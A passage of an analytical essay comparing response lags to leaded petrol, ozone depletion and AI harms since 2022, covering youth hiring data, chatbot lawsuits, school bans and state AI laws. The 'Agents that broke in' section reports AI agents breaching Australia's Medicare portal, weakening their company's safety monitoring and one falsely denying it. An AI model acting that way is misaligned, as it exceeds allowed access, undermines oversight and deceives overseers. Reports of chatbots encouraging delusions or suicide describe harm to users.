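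In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits on lead in petrol. By then the national health survey had shown that average blood lead fell 37% between 1976 and 1980, roughly in step with the amount of lead used in petrol. The EPA tightened the rules instead, cut the permitted amount by about 90% in 1985 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

American children aged one to five had an average of 15.0 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976–80 and 3.6 in 1988–91. The share at or above 10 fell from 88% to 9%, and the average is now below 1. By the formula above, the fall from 15.0 to 3.6 corresponds to a gain of nearly four IQ points per child. The reduction of lead in petrol was probably the largest cause, since levels fell together in adults and children, in cities and in the country. Food companies also stopped soldering cans with lead,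 and fewer homes had fresh lead paint.

Leaded petrol lasted much longer elsewhere. Less than twenty years before its use ended worldwide, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*. The UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it in 2002. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec admitted in court to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the lead additive. Algeria was the last country to stop, when its reserves ran out in July 2021. The UN estimates that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and saves $2.44 trillion. The dollar figure comes from a 2010 study led from a California university, according to East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, so it is better treated as a rough estimate.

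### A treaty before the proof

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases that could poison a family if they leaked, but CFCs are neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and nobody saw any harm in them for more than forty years.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that their stability was the danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

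$$\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_3}\rightarrow\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O}\rightarrow\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

When scientists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, no instrument had yet recorded a loss. Even so, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. These bans cost little because other propellants worked nearly as well. CFC makers fought wider limits, and sales for cooling, foam and cleaning electronics kept growing. Concern also faded as estimates of the damage fell. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would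 eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but in 1984 it estimated 2 to 4%.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had dropped by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. The British team had taken readings with an old instrument at the same place since the 1950s, which gave them a fixed baseline.

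The ozone hole helped to bring about the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, by showing the public that the ozone layer could change quickly. Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole, and American negotiators deliberately based their case on the original theory rather than on the hole. The research flights that tied the hole to chlorine were still under way when the treaty was signed. It also helped that President Reagan's economic advisers had compared the costs of controls with the skin cancers avoided and found the controls well worth having.

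A deal on CFCs was easier to reach because a small group of chemical companies made nearly all the world's supply, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. Negotiators could meet all of these companies, which would have been impossible with the people who used London's millions of fireplaces. DuPont also stood to gain from selling the substitutes.

The treaty was possible partly because substitutes existed, but it also prompted the development of others. Spray cans already had alternatives, but DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes for refrigerators around 1980, because nobody would pay more for them without regulation. In 1986 it announced that replacements could be ready in about five years if governments created a market, which the treaty did.

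The first version of the treaty was weak. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, gave poor countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Without later changes, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. But the treaty allowed a large majority of members to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, without each parliament ratifying the change. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. In November 2026 they agreed on US$695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty.

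The replacement chemicals also caused some harm. The first ones still damaged ozone, though less. The hydrofluorocarbons that came next do not damage ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 members amended the treaty in Kigali to reduce these too. The amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). In Rimányi's terms, the switch to substitutes was market adaptation, and members could amend the treaty in response.

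### How well the ozone layer is recovering

The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN weather agency WMO, gives the projections from the 2022 scientific assessment, the last one published in full: ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA.

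A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, with 36.7 million tonnes of ozone missing at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. In 2026 the hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at its height, the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat puts this down mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Weather can hide a recovery as easily as a decline, so Diamond's creeping normalcy works in both directions here.

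In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) calculated at which heights and in which months ozone should increase if falling chlorine is the cause, and found the same pattern in satellite data since 2005. This is stronger evidence than a rising average, because weather is unlikely to produce the whole pattern. The Montreal Protocol therefore counts as a correction.

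The ozone layer is recovering more slowly than people expected. Scientists measure the threat to it by the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere. A 2006 report projected that chlorine would return to pre-1980 levels in 2049, and the 2022 assessment moved that date to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the delay to changes in the models, leaks from old equipment and some production that the Montreal Protocol allows.

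That production is for feedstocks, chemicals that a factory turns into something else. Negotiators exempted them because they expected only 0.5% to leak and use to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that about 3.6% leaks and that use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Leaks are therefore about 19 times as large as they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5% leaked. If this goes on, chlorine over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level in about 2073, seven years later than if leaks were as low as the negotiators assumed. (This date is for chlorine, so it does not contradict the 2040 date for ozone over most of the world.)

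Members could limit feedstock leaks, as they have closed other gaps. In 2018 measurements at monitoring stations showed that someone was making a banned CFC again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions dropped after the Chinese authorities acted. This was possible because the air was being monitored. In November 2026 members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

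Even with these gaps, the response came before most of the damage would have occurred. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the treaty would prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

### Dating the three responses

| | Onset | Recognition | First binding measure | Response lag | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke in London | 1873, fog deaths | 1954, Beaver report | 1956, Clean Air Act | 83 years | 1890s, fogs become rarer |
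| Leaded petrol in the US | 1924, worker deaths | 1973, EPA | 1973, limit on lead | 49 years | 1976 or earlier |
| Ozone layer | Late 1970s | 1976, National Academy | 1987, Montreal Protocol | About 8 years | About 2000 |

The lag for London depends heavily on which law counts. Parliament regulated smoke from the city's furnaces in 1853, twenty years before the onset in the table, so counting that law removes the lag. The 1956 date is fairer because the earlier laws left out the fires that did much of the damage. The onset date also makes the lag look too short, since smoke was surely killing Londoners long before anyone counted weekly deaths. For ozone, by contrast, the American ban on spray cans came in 1978, at about the time the loss first became visible in hindsight, so the lag for that use was roughly zero.

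A sudden event came before each of these responses, but the lead deaths of 1924 show that such an event is not enough to bring one about. Those deaths were as dramatic as any later event, yet the United States got used to leaded petrol because the men who died had handled the pure additive and drivers seemed fine. Carmakers that needed unleaded petrol for their catalytic converters did more than any disaster to end the delay in removing lead.

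### The wider record of early warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers ozone in its first volume, in a chapter by Farman, and lead in its second, in a chapter Needleman co-wrote. Few people knew more about either subject, but Needleman had spent years fighting the lead industry and was not a neutral judge of its behaviour. The outline of the lead story does not depend on his account, because the 1925 hearing, the court case and the blood surveys are all on the public record.

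A more serious objection is that the volumes mostly collect warnings that turned out to be right, a limitation the European Environment Agency later acknowledged in the first volume. Cambridge Network summarises the view of critics who consider precaution a blunt instrument against new technology. These critics can fairly reply that such a list will always make more precaution look wise.

The agency responded with a study by Hansen and Tickner, who accepted very few of the alleged false alarms as genuine. According to Irish Environment, the 2013 volume concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" as a reason to avoid precaution, and blamed the belief in them partly on companies that manufacture doubt. A company did manufacture doubt about leaded petrol. But a count of false alarms leaves out what each unnecessary rule cost, and a few expensive mistakes could cost more than many minor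 ones. It also leaves out products that companies never launched for fear of the rules.

Whether a warning counts as false can also depend on when it is judged. In 1984, when the expected ozone loss had fallen to 2 to 4%, a sceptic could reasonably have called the American ban on CFCs in spray cans needless. Farman's paper reported large ozone losses over Antarctica the following May.

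## Harms from AI and the responses to them since 2022

It is too early to know which warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are false alarms. OpenAI brought the technology to the general public in November 2022 with its chatbot ChatGPT, so researchers have about four years of data. Companies also replace the systems faster than anyone can study them. Any dates for AI harms are provisional, and some of these harms may turn out to be small or to have another cause.

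Some possible harms from AI build up slowly, such as a shortage of first jobs for young people or a loss of skill among people who let a chatbot do their work. Others are sudden, such as a break-in to a computer system by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Governments have so far done much more about sudden harms than about slow ones.

### Fewer first jobs

The best-measured candidate for a slow harm is a widening employment gap among young American workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in different occupations, and counts an occupation as exposed if AI could do or speed up much of its work. By June 2026, employment of these workers in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed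 ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The figure of 19% does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is therefore

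$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx0.19$$

For every 100 jobs that young people held in occupations exposed to AI in 2022, they held 89 in 2026. They would have held 110 if those jobs had grown at the same pace as jobs in other occupations. Of the 21 missing jobs, 11 had existed in 2022 and 10 were never created, which makes those 10 hard to notice.

Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay barely changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist with their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while it grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practice. New graduates have little practical experience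 and plenty of textbook knowledge, which systems trained on text are good at reproducing.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in permanent contracts in France in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, the country's central bank. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% lower in March 2026 than in November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, and 7.5% lower in the least exposed. The exposed occupations were hiring about 75,000 fewer young people a year. But young people already in those jobs were also leaving less often. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

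A hypothetical employer shows why this is hard to spot. Suppose 100 young people used to join each year and 100 used to leave. If both numbers fell by as much as they did in France, 72 would join and 77 would leave. Each year, 28 fewer young people would get a job there, but the workforce would shrink by only five. Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between companies that used AI intensively and other companies. As with the jobless miners of the British coalfields, an official who watched only the usual total would miss most of the change.

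The same example allows a more innocent explanation, that up to 23 of the 28 missing hires were replacements nobody needed because fewer people had left. People tend to stay in their jobs when the economy is weak. But a weak economy would have to have hit the exposed occupations much harder than the others, and there is some evidence against that in one industry. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), of the French statistics office INSEE, found that employment in computer programming had begun to fall in the previous two years in both France and the United States while the industry's value added was rising. Companies short of customers would normally have produced less.

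Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Sweden, a study described in Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributed part of young people's difficulty in finding work to AI, especially among software developers and customer service staff. In Canada, however, Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, another Statistics Canada study in November 2026 found little evidence that AI had caused the decline, which had also occurred in jobs with little exposure to AI.

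*The Weakest Link*, a paper from the Canadian economic research centre CSLS, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canada's youth unemployment to weak hiring, and cites the slowing economy as part of the reason. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019 the risk of unemployment had risen in occupations highly exposed to AI because people without work took longer to find it. Workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job.

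### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and give several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks once they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before people widely used generative AI. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported a 16% decline after removing changes that affected whole companies, such as a general hiring freeze. In the 2026 revision, such estimates still show a decline, but they depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation.

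Remote work may explain the fall in hiring of beginners better than AI does. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, since both involve sitting at a computer. Companies may also be less keen to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, a job's exposure to either remote work or AI appears to predict a fall in hiring of beginners when examined on its own. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI largely disappeared.

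A little algebra explains how this can happen. Let $a$ be the true effect of AI exposure on junior hiring and $w$ the true effect of remote work, each for an increase of one standard deviation, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two exposures. A study that leaves out remote work will estimate the effect of AI as

$$\hat a=a+\rho w$$

If remote work cut junior hiring by 10%, AI had no effect and the correlation were 0.8, the study's estimate of AI's effect would be an 8% cut in junior hiring.

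Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether remote work explained the gap they found, and the gap remained. They also point out that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline is more than the reversal of a pandemic boom. The question is still unsettled. One study measures hires and the other employment, and exposure to AI is so highly correlated with exposure to remote work that any attempt to separate their effects is somewhat fragile.

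Rising interest rates are another possible explanation. A Brookings review cites a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that adverts for exposed jobs started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released and at about the time borrowing became more expensive. Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation, because the gap for young workers kept widening well after rates peaked. The review also cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less among workers in exposed occupations than among others. Their survey data covered all ages, with too few people to draw firm conclusions about 22-year-olds.

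Companies' own explanations for lay-offs are weak evidence of whether AI caused them. The Brookings review notes that a chief executive can blame AI with more pride than they can admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. It concludes that it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

That was reasonable when the gap was new, but the gap has since grown for another year. AI is probably responsible for part of it, because the gap is largest where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. But treating the full 19% as damage done by AI would be a mistake.

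### Harm to people who use chatbots

Chatbots may also harm the people who talk to them. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

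These are allegations, and even if the states prove them, the cases would show what happened to particular people, not how common the harm is. With so many users, some who become suicidal will have been talking to a chatbot whether or not it harmed them. To find out whether chatbots raise the number of suicides, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access, as Braghieri and colleagues did for Facebook at American colleges. Chatbots may also have talked some people out of suicide, and those people do not appear in court records.

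Using AI may also make people less able to work on their own. In April 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford, MIT and UCLA reported experiments in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then continued without it. They did better while they had the assistant, but afterwards they did worse than people who had worked alone from the start, and they gave up more often. Because participants were assigned at random, this is good evidence that using the assistant caused the difference. But the sessions were short, and a drop in effort after losing a convenient tool may wear off by the next day.

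If the loss of skill does not wear off, it would be a very slow harm and hard to detect. Teachers and managers would see better essays and reports for as long as the AI assistant was available. Only a test without AI would reveal the loss, and only if people had taken the same test before they started relying on the assistant, which for many adult skills they had not.

### Agents that broke in

Sudden incidents are easier to date than slowly accumulating harms. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June. In the best-known case, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely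 unacceptable", and by November the government was preparing stricter rules for AI.

On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, according to ABC News. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

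The Medicare case involved one system, one company and one month, so no one had to look for a trend, and a prime minister commented within weeks of finding out. This was much faster than any response on jobs for young people, although the damage was apparently small. Still, the government knew nothing about it for three months, so even a sudden event has to be reported before officials can respond. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from OpenAI. It deserves some credit for publishing them, but we can't tell from the number of published cases how many there were, or whether other companies had fewer incidents or only published fewer.

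### Which harm each response covers

The table lists the main American responses and the harms they concern.

| Response | Date | Harm concerned | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York law on companion chatbots | In force November 2025 | Users at risk of suicide | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Catastrophic incidents | Binding |
| Suits by Florida and eight other states | June and October 2026 | Harm to chatbot users, especially children | Undecided |
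| School bans in New York City and Los Angeles | September 2026 | Pupils' learning | Local rules |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Failures of control inside AI companies | Voluntary |
| Local votes on data centres | November 2026 | Electricity bills, water use, air pollution | Mostly binding, local |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Catastrophic incidents | Binding |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Catastrophic incidents | Binding |

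The three state laws on the most advanced AI systems, in California, New York and Illinois, are similar. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. According to The Paypers, New York's law allows 72 hours, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

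California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition is sensible for a law about disasters, but the single-incident requirement largely excludes slow harms. If AI prevented 100,000 young people a year from finding a first job, no company would have to report it, because no single incident would have caused it.

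The White House accord has more members but is weaker, because its commitments are voluntary. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. A company that missed either deadline would not be breaking the law, so the accord does not count as a binding measure.

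New York was quicker to act on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Its law requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California followed with a similar law in January 2026. Both laws came before the states' suits against OpenAI. Nobody has yet published a good measure of whether the laws have reduced harm.

The school bans are the closest thing to a response to lost skills. According to Education Week, New York City's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. Both districts acted within months of the April experiments but may well have done so anyway, since teachers had been complaining about AI-written homework for years. Schools can keep AI out of the classroom more easily than out of the home. Australia's age limit on social media was also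 hard to enforce at home, and most children there kept using the platforms.

Voters have most clearly opposed data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A proposed data centre has an address and a planning date, and local people can vote for or against it. Opponents mostly objected to higher bills, water use and polluted air, so the votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI's other effects.

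### Help for people who were never hired

None of the measures in the table pays, retrains or finds work for people who have lost their jobs to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), from the French Treasury, calls for support for affected workers but concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. A government that waits for certainty about the total effect may wait a long time, as economists did when they tracked national averages during the China trade shock.

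Older laws help some people who lose their jobs to AI. The American rule on notice of mass lay-offs applies whatever the cause, including AI, but Trade Adjustment Assistance covered only jobs lost to trade and has lapsed. The closest match is the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers, which since 2021 has been able to pay part of the cost of retraining and job-search help after large redundancies, including those caused by automation. An application normally requires at least 200 redundancies.

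Evidence from the United States, France and Canada indicates that the harm begins when people are not hired, but all of these laws are designed for harm that begins when somebody loses a job. A 23-year-old who has sent out 200 applications has received no redundancy notice and belongs to no group of redundant workers. In the United States they may not qualify for unemployment insurance either, because it depends on past earnings. Even a generous new programme for displaced workers would miss most of the people behind the 19% gap if it used the usual definition of displacement.

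A programme could avoid this by, for example, subsidising first jobs in exposed occupations or paying for training without asking why someone is out of work. It would also help young people whose difficulties come from interest rates or remote work. That would be a problem for officials who want to spend only on harm from AI, but arguably not for the young people.

### Is concern rising or fading?

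Americans' concern about AI has not faded as the technology has spread, which suggests that they are not getting used to its harms. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

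An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. Its question differed from Pew's, so it can't extend Pew's series, but it gives no sign that concern is fading. In France, 62% of people in a 2025 survey cited by DG Trésor thought that AI puts jobs at risk.

These figures are evidence against the simplest form of habituation, in which people stop minding, but weaker evidence against a shifting baseline. AI did far more in 2025 than in 2023, and more people used it, so a steady 50% may mean that each year people judged a larger change against a more recent idea of normal. The Pew question is also broad. Someone might answer "more concerned" because of deepfakes, cheating at school or a fear that AI will escape human control, without considering whether young people can find work.

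A poll of the people most affected would be more informative, but it is hard to conduct because many of them do not know that they are affected. When a steelworks closes, people in the town know why, but a rejected job applicant usually gets a short email or no reply, and cannot tell whether the employer chose somebody else, froze hiring or automated the work. The exposed office jobs are also spread fairly evenly across the country, according to the Brookings review, which describes this as mildly encouraging because people may find other work nearby. The even spread also means that job losses would not be concentrated in one place that a member of Congress could visit, as steel losses were in Youngstown.

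### Provisional dates

| Harm | Onset | Recognition | First binding measure | Response lag | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations | Late 2022 | Disputed, first major study August 2025 | None aimed at it | Four years so far | None by June 2026 |
| Harm to chatbot users | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 | 2025, New York | One or two years | Unknown |
| Loss of skill through reliance on AI | Unknown | None yet | September 2026, school bans | Unknown | Unknown |

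The table leaves out the agent incidents because each happened on a particular date. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, well before the cases OpenAI published, so at least one legislature acted on sudden harms in advance.

The first row is the least certain. If later research supports Lambert and Schindler, AI will no longer belong in that row, and governments will have been right not to pass a law about AI and jobs, though the young people will still have lacked work. If it supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the first good evidence will have come less than three years after the harm began, compared with about twelve years for the China trade shock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month, so a turning point should be visible soon after it happens. Opioid researchers had no data this timely when fentanyl arrived.

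The rows on chatbots and skills have no such series. Courts will decide over the next few years whether particular companies are liable, but they are unlikely to establish how many people chatbots have harmed. Data on skills would have to come from repeated tests of the same people without AI, beginning soon, while some people have not yet come to rely on it.

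## What separates quick responses from slow ones

The harms from AI are too recent to have a known outcome, but most of the older harms have one. The table compares their dates, with three rows for industrial decline because the three countries responded so differently.

| Harm | Onset | Recognition | First binding measure | Response lag | Turning point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steel towns | 1977 | 1978 | 1988, notice of lay-offs | 11 years | None by 2017 | Blocked |
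| British coalfields | 1985 | 1996 | 1998, Task Force | 13 years | Early 2000s | Harm moved to the benefit rolls |
| The Ruhr | 1958 | 1958 | About 1958, subsidies | 0–2 years | About 1988 | Partly corrected |
| China trade shock | 2001 | 2013 | 2009, tyre tariff and wider aid | 8 years | Mixed | Blocked, then too little |
| Opioids | 1996 | 2011 | 2001, new label | 5 years | 2023 | Failed, harm moved to other drugs |
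| Social media | 2012 | 2023 | 2024, Australian age limit | 12 years | None measured | Failing so far |
| Coal smoke in London | 1873 | 1954 | 1956, Clean Air Act | 83 years | 1890s | Corrected, with help from gas and electricity |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1924 | 1973 | 1973, limit on lead | 49 years | 1976 or earlier | Corrected |
| Ozone layer | Late 1970s | 1976 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | About 8 years | About 2000 | Corrected |

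Three of the recognition dates are new here. The date is 1978 for the steel towns because the US government began to act against cheap imported steel that year, 1996 for the British coalfields because Beatty and Fothergill published their study then, and 1958 for the Ruhr because subsidies began that year, at the start of the crisis.

The median lag is 11 years. In the cases of the coalfields, social media, smoke and lead, governments acted within two years of recognition of the harm, so most of the delay came before recognition. The ozone treaty, however, came 11 years after recognition, and the first measures on opioids and Chinese imports came before it. Even where action quickly followed recognition, recognition may have been the first step of the response instead of its cause, because a government that appoints a committee on smoke is usually already under pressure to act.

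A short lag does not guarantee success either. Opioids had the second-shortest lag, but the first measure did little, and two of the three corrected harms had by far the longest lags.

### How far the lags move

Most of the lags depend heavily on the choice of onset. The next table gives other years that a reasonable person might pick.

| Harm | Lag with an earlier onset | Lag with a later onset |
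|---|---|---|
| British coalfields | 19 years (about 1979, incapacity claims start rising) | – |
| China trade shock | 18 years (1991, imports start growing) | – |
| Opioids | 22 years (1979, overdoses already rising) | 1 year (2000, reports of widespread abuse) |
| Social media | 20 years (2004, Facebook starts) | – |
| Coal smoke in London | About 650 years (early 1300s, royal ban) | 4 years (1952, the great smog) |
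| Leaded petrol in the US | – | 8 years (1965, Patterson's estimate) |
| Ozone layer | – | 2 years (1985, the ozone hole) |

The Ruhr's lag stays at three years or less even if onset moves back to 1957, when mining employment was still at its height. The steel towns' lag can only get longer, because the mills were in trouble for some years before the first one closed. The lag for London's smoke changes the most, from 4 years to about 650, and the opioid response goes from one of the quickest to slower than any response to job losses. So the ranking in the middle of the table means little. The later onset dates for smoke and lead also leave out the decades when most people put up with the harm, the decades that matter for judging whether they got used to it.

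### Does interest fade before governments act?

Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that public attention to American domestic problems follows a cycle. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage they find out what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. They become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programmes created at the peak usually survive.

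Leaded petrol in the 1920s comes closest to this pattern. The factory deaths alarmed the public and sales stopped, but within two years the subject had almost disappeared. An official committee had found no good grounds for a ban, so people who believed it had no reason to stay worried. Costs had little to do with it. The steel towns may also fit, since the 1978 bill to help workers take over plants never passed, but it is hard to tell whether this was due to fading interest or plain opposition.

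Other cases don't fit this pattern well. States and local governments were still filing lawsuits over opioids about twenty years after the first warnings. After the London smog, Macmillan advised looking busy, in effect betting that interest would fade, but the government still had to promise a law.

Downs also claimed that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards. This was true of London, where fogs had been getting rarer for about sixty years when Parliament acted. It may also be true of American teenagers, whose rate of depression had started to fall by the time of the Surgeon General's advisory. But it was wrong for opioids, since annual deaths more than doubled after the CDC named the epidemic.

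His account of which problems go through the cycle fits these cases better. He says they mostly hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, while the arrangements behind them benefit a majority or a powerful few. Steelworkers, miners, furniture makers and people addicted to painkillers are all minorities. The three harms that governments corrected, from smoke, lead and ultraviolet light, reached nearly everybody. This fits poorly with Diamond's explanation of blocked responses, in which losers fail because they are many and each loses little. The Ruhr is the exception, since the harm there fell on a minority and still got a generous response.

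Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the cycle on the federal government. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when an agency or office was created, replaced or abolished, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak, which came during or just after the height of public concern. In the areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing was an exception, with 16 changes in the 1930s, before its 1940s peak, and an average of about 16 a decade afterwards. Peters and Hogwood acknowledged that reorganising an office can leave its policy unchanged.

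Still, a brief alarm can do lasting good if it creates institutions that remain after public attention fades. The Montreal Protocol is the best example in the table, because its members kept tightening it at meetings that few people outside the field followed.

### Does the public correct a shortfall?

On Downs's account the public loses interest even though the problem remains. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, describes a public that keeps asking until it gets roughly what it wants. Let $P^*$ be the level of policy people prefer and $P$ the level they have. Their demand for more is

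$$R=P^*-P$$

When government does more, $R$ shrinks and the pressure eases, as a thermostat switches off the heating once a room is warm. If this worked for slow harms, a government that did too little would stay under pressure until it did enough.

Wlezien tested the thermostat model using yearly surveys that asked whether the United States was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. He calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little", then compared changes in net support with changes in the money Congress voted between 1977 and 1991. The model worked well for defence. A 1% increase in the defence budget lowered net support for further increases by 2.7 points, after adjusting for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

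For cities, education, the environment, health and welfare it barely worked. Only welfare showed a detectable response to its own budget. People did respond when he added the five budgets together, but a 1% increase in the total lowered net support by only 0.18 points. A change of about 4% in the defence budget would therefore shift opinion by ten points, while social programmes would need a change of more than 50%. (No change that large occurred, so this is only a way to compare the two numbers.)

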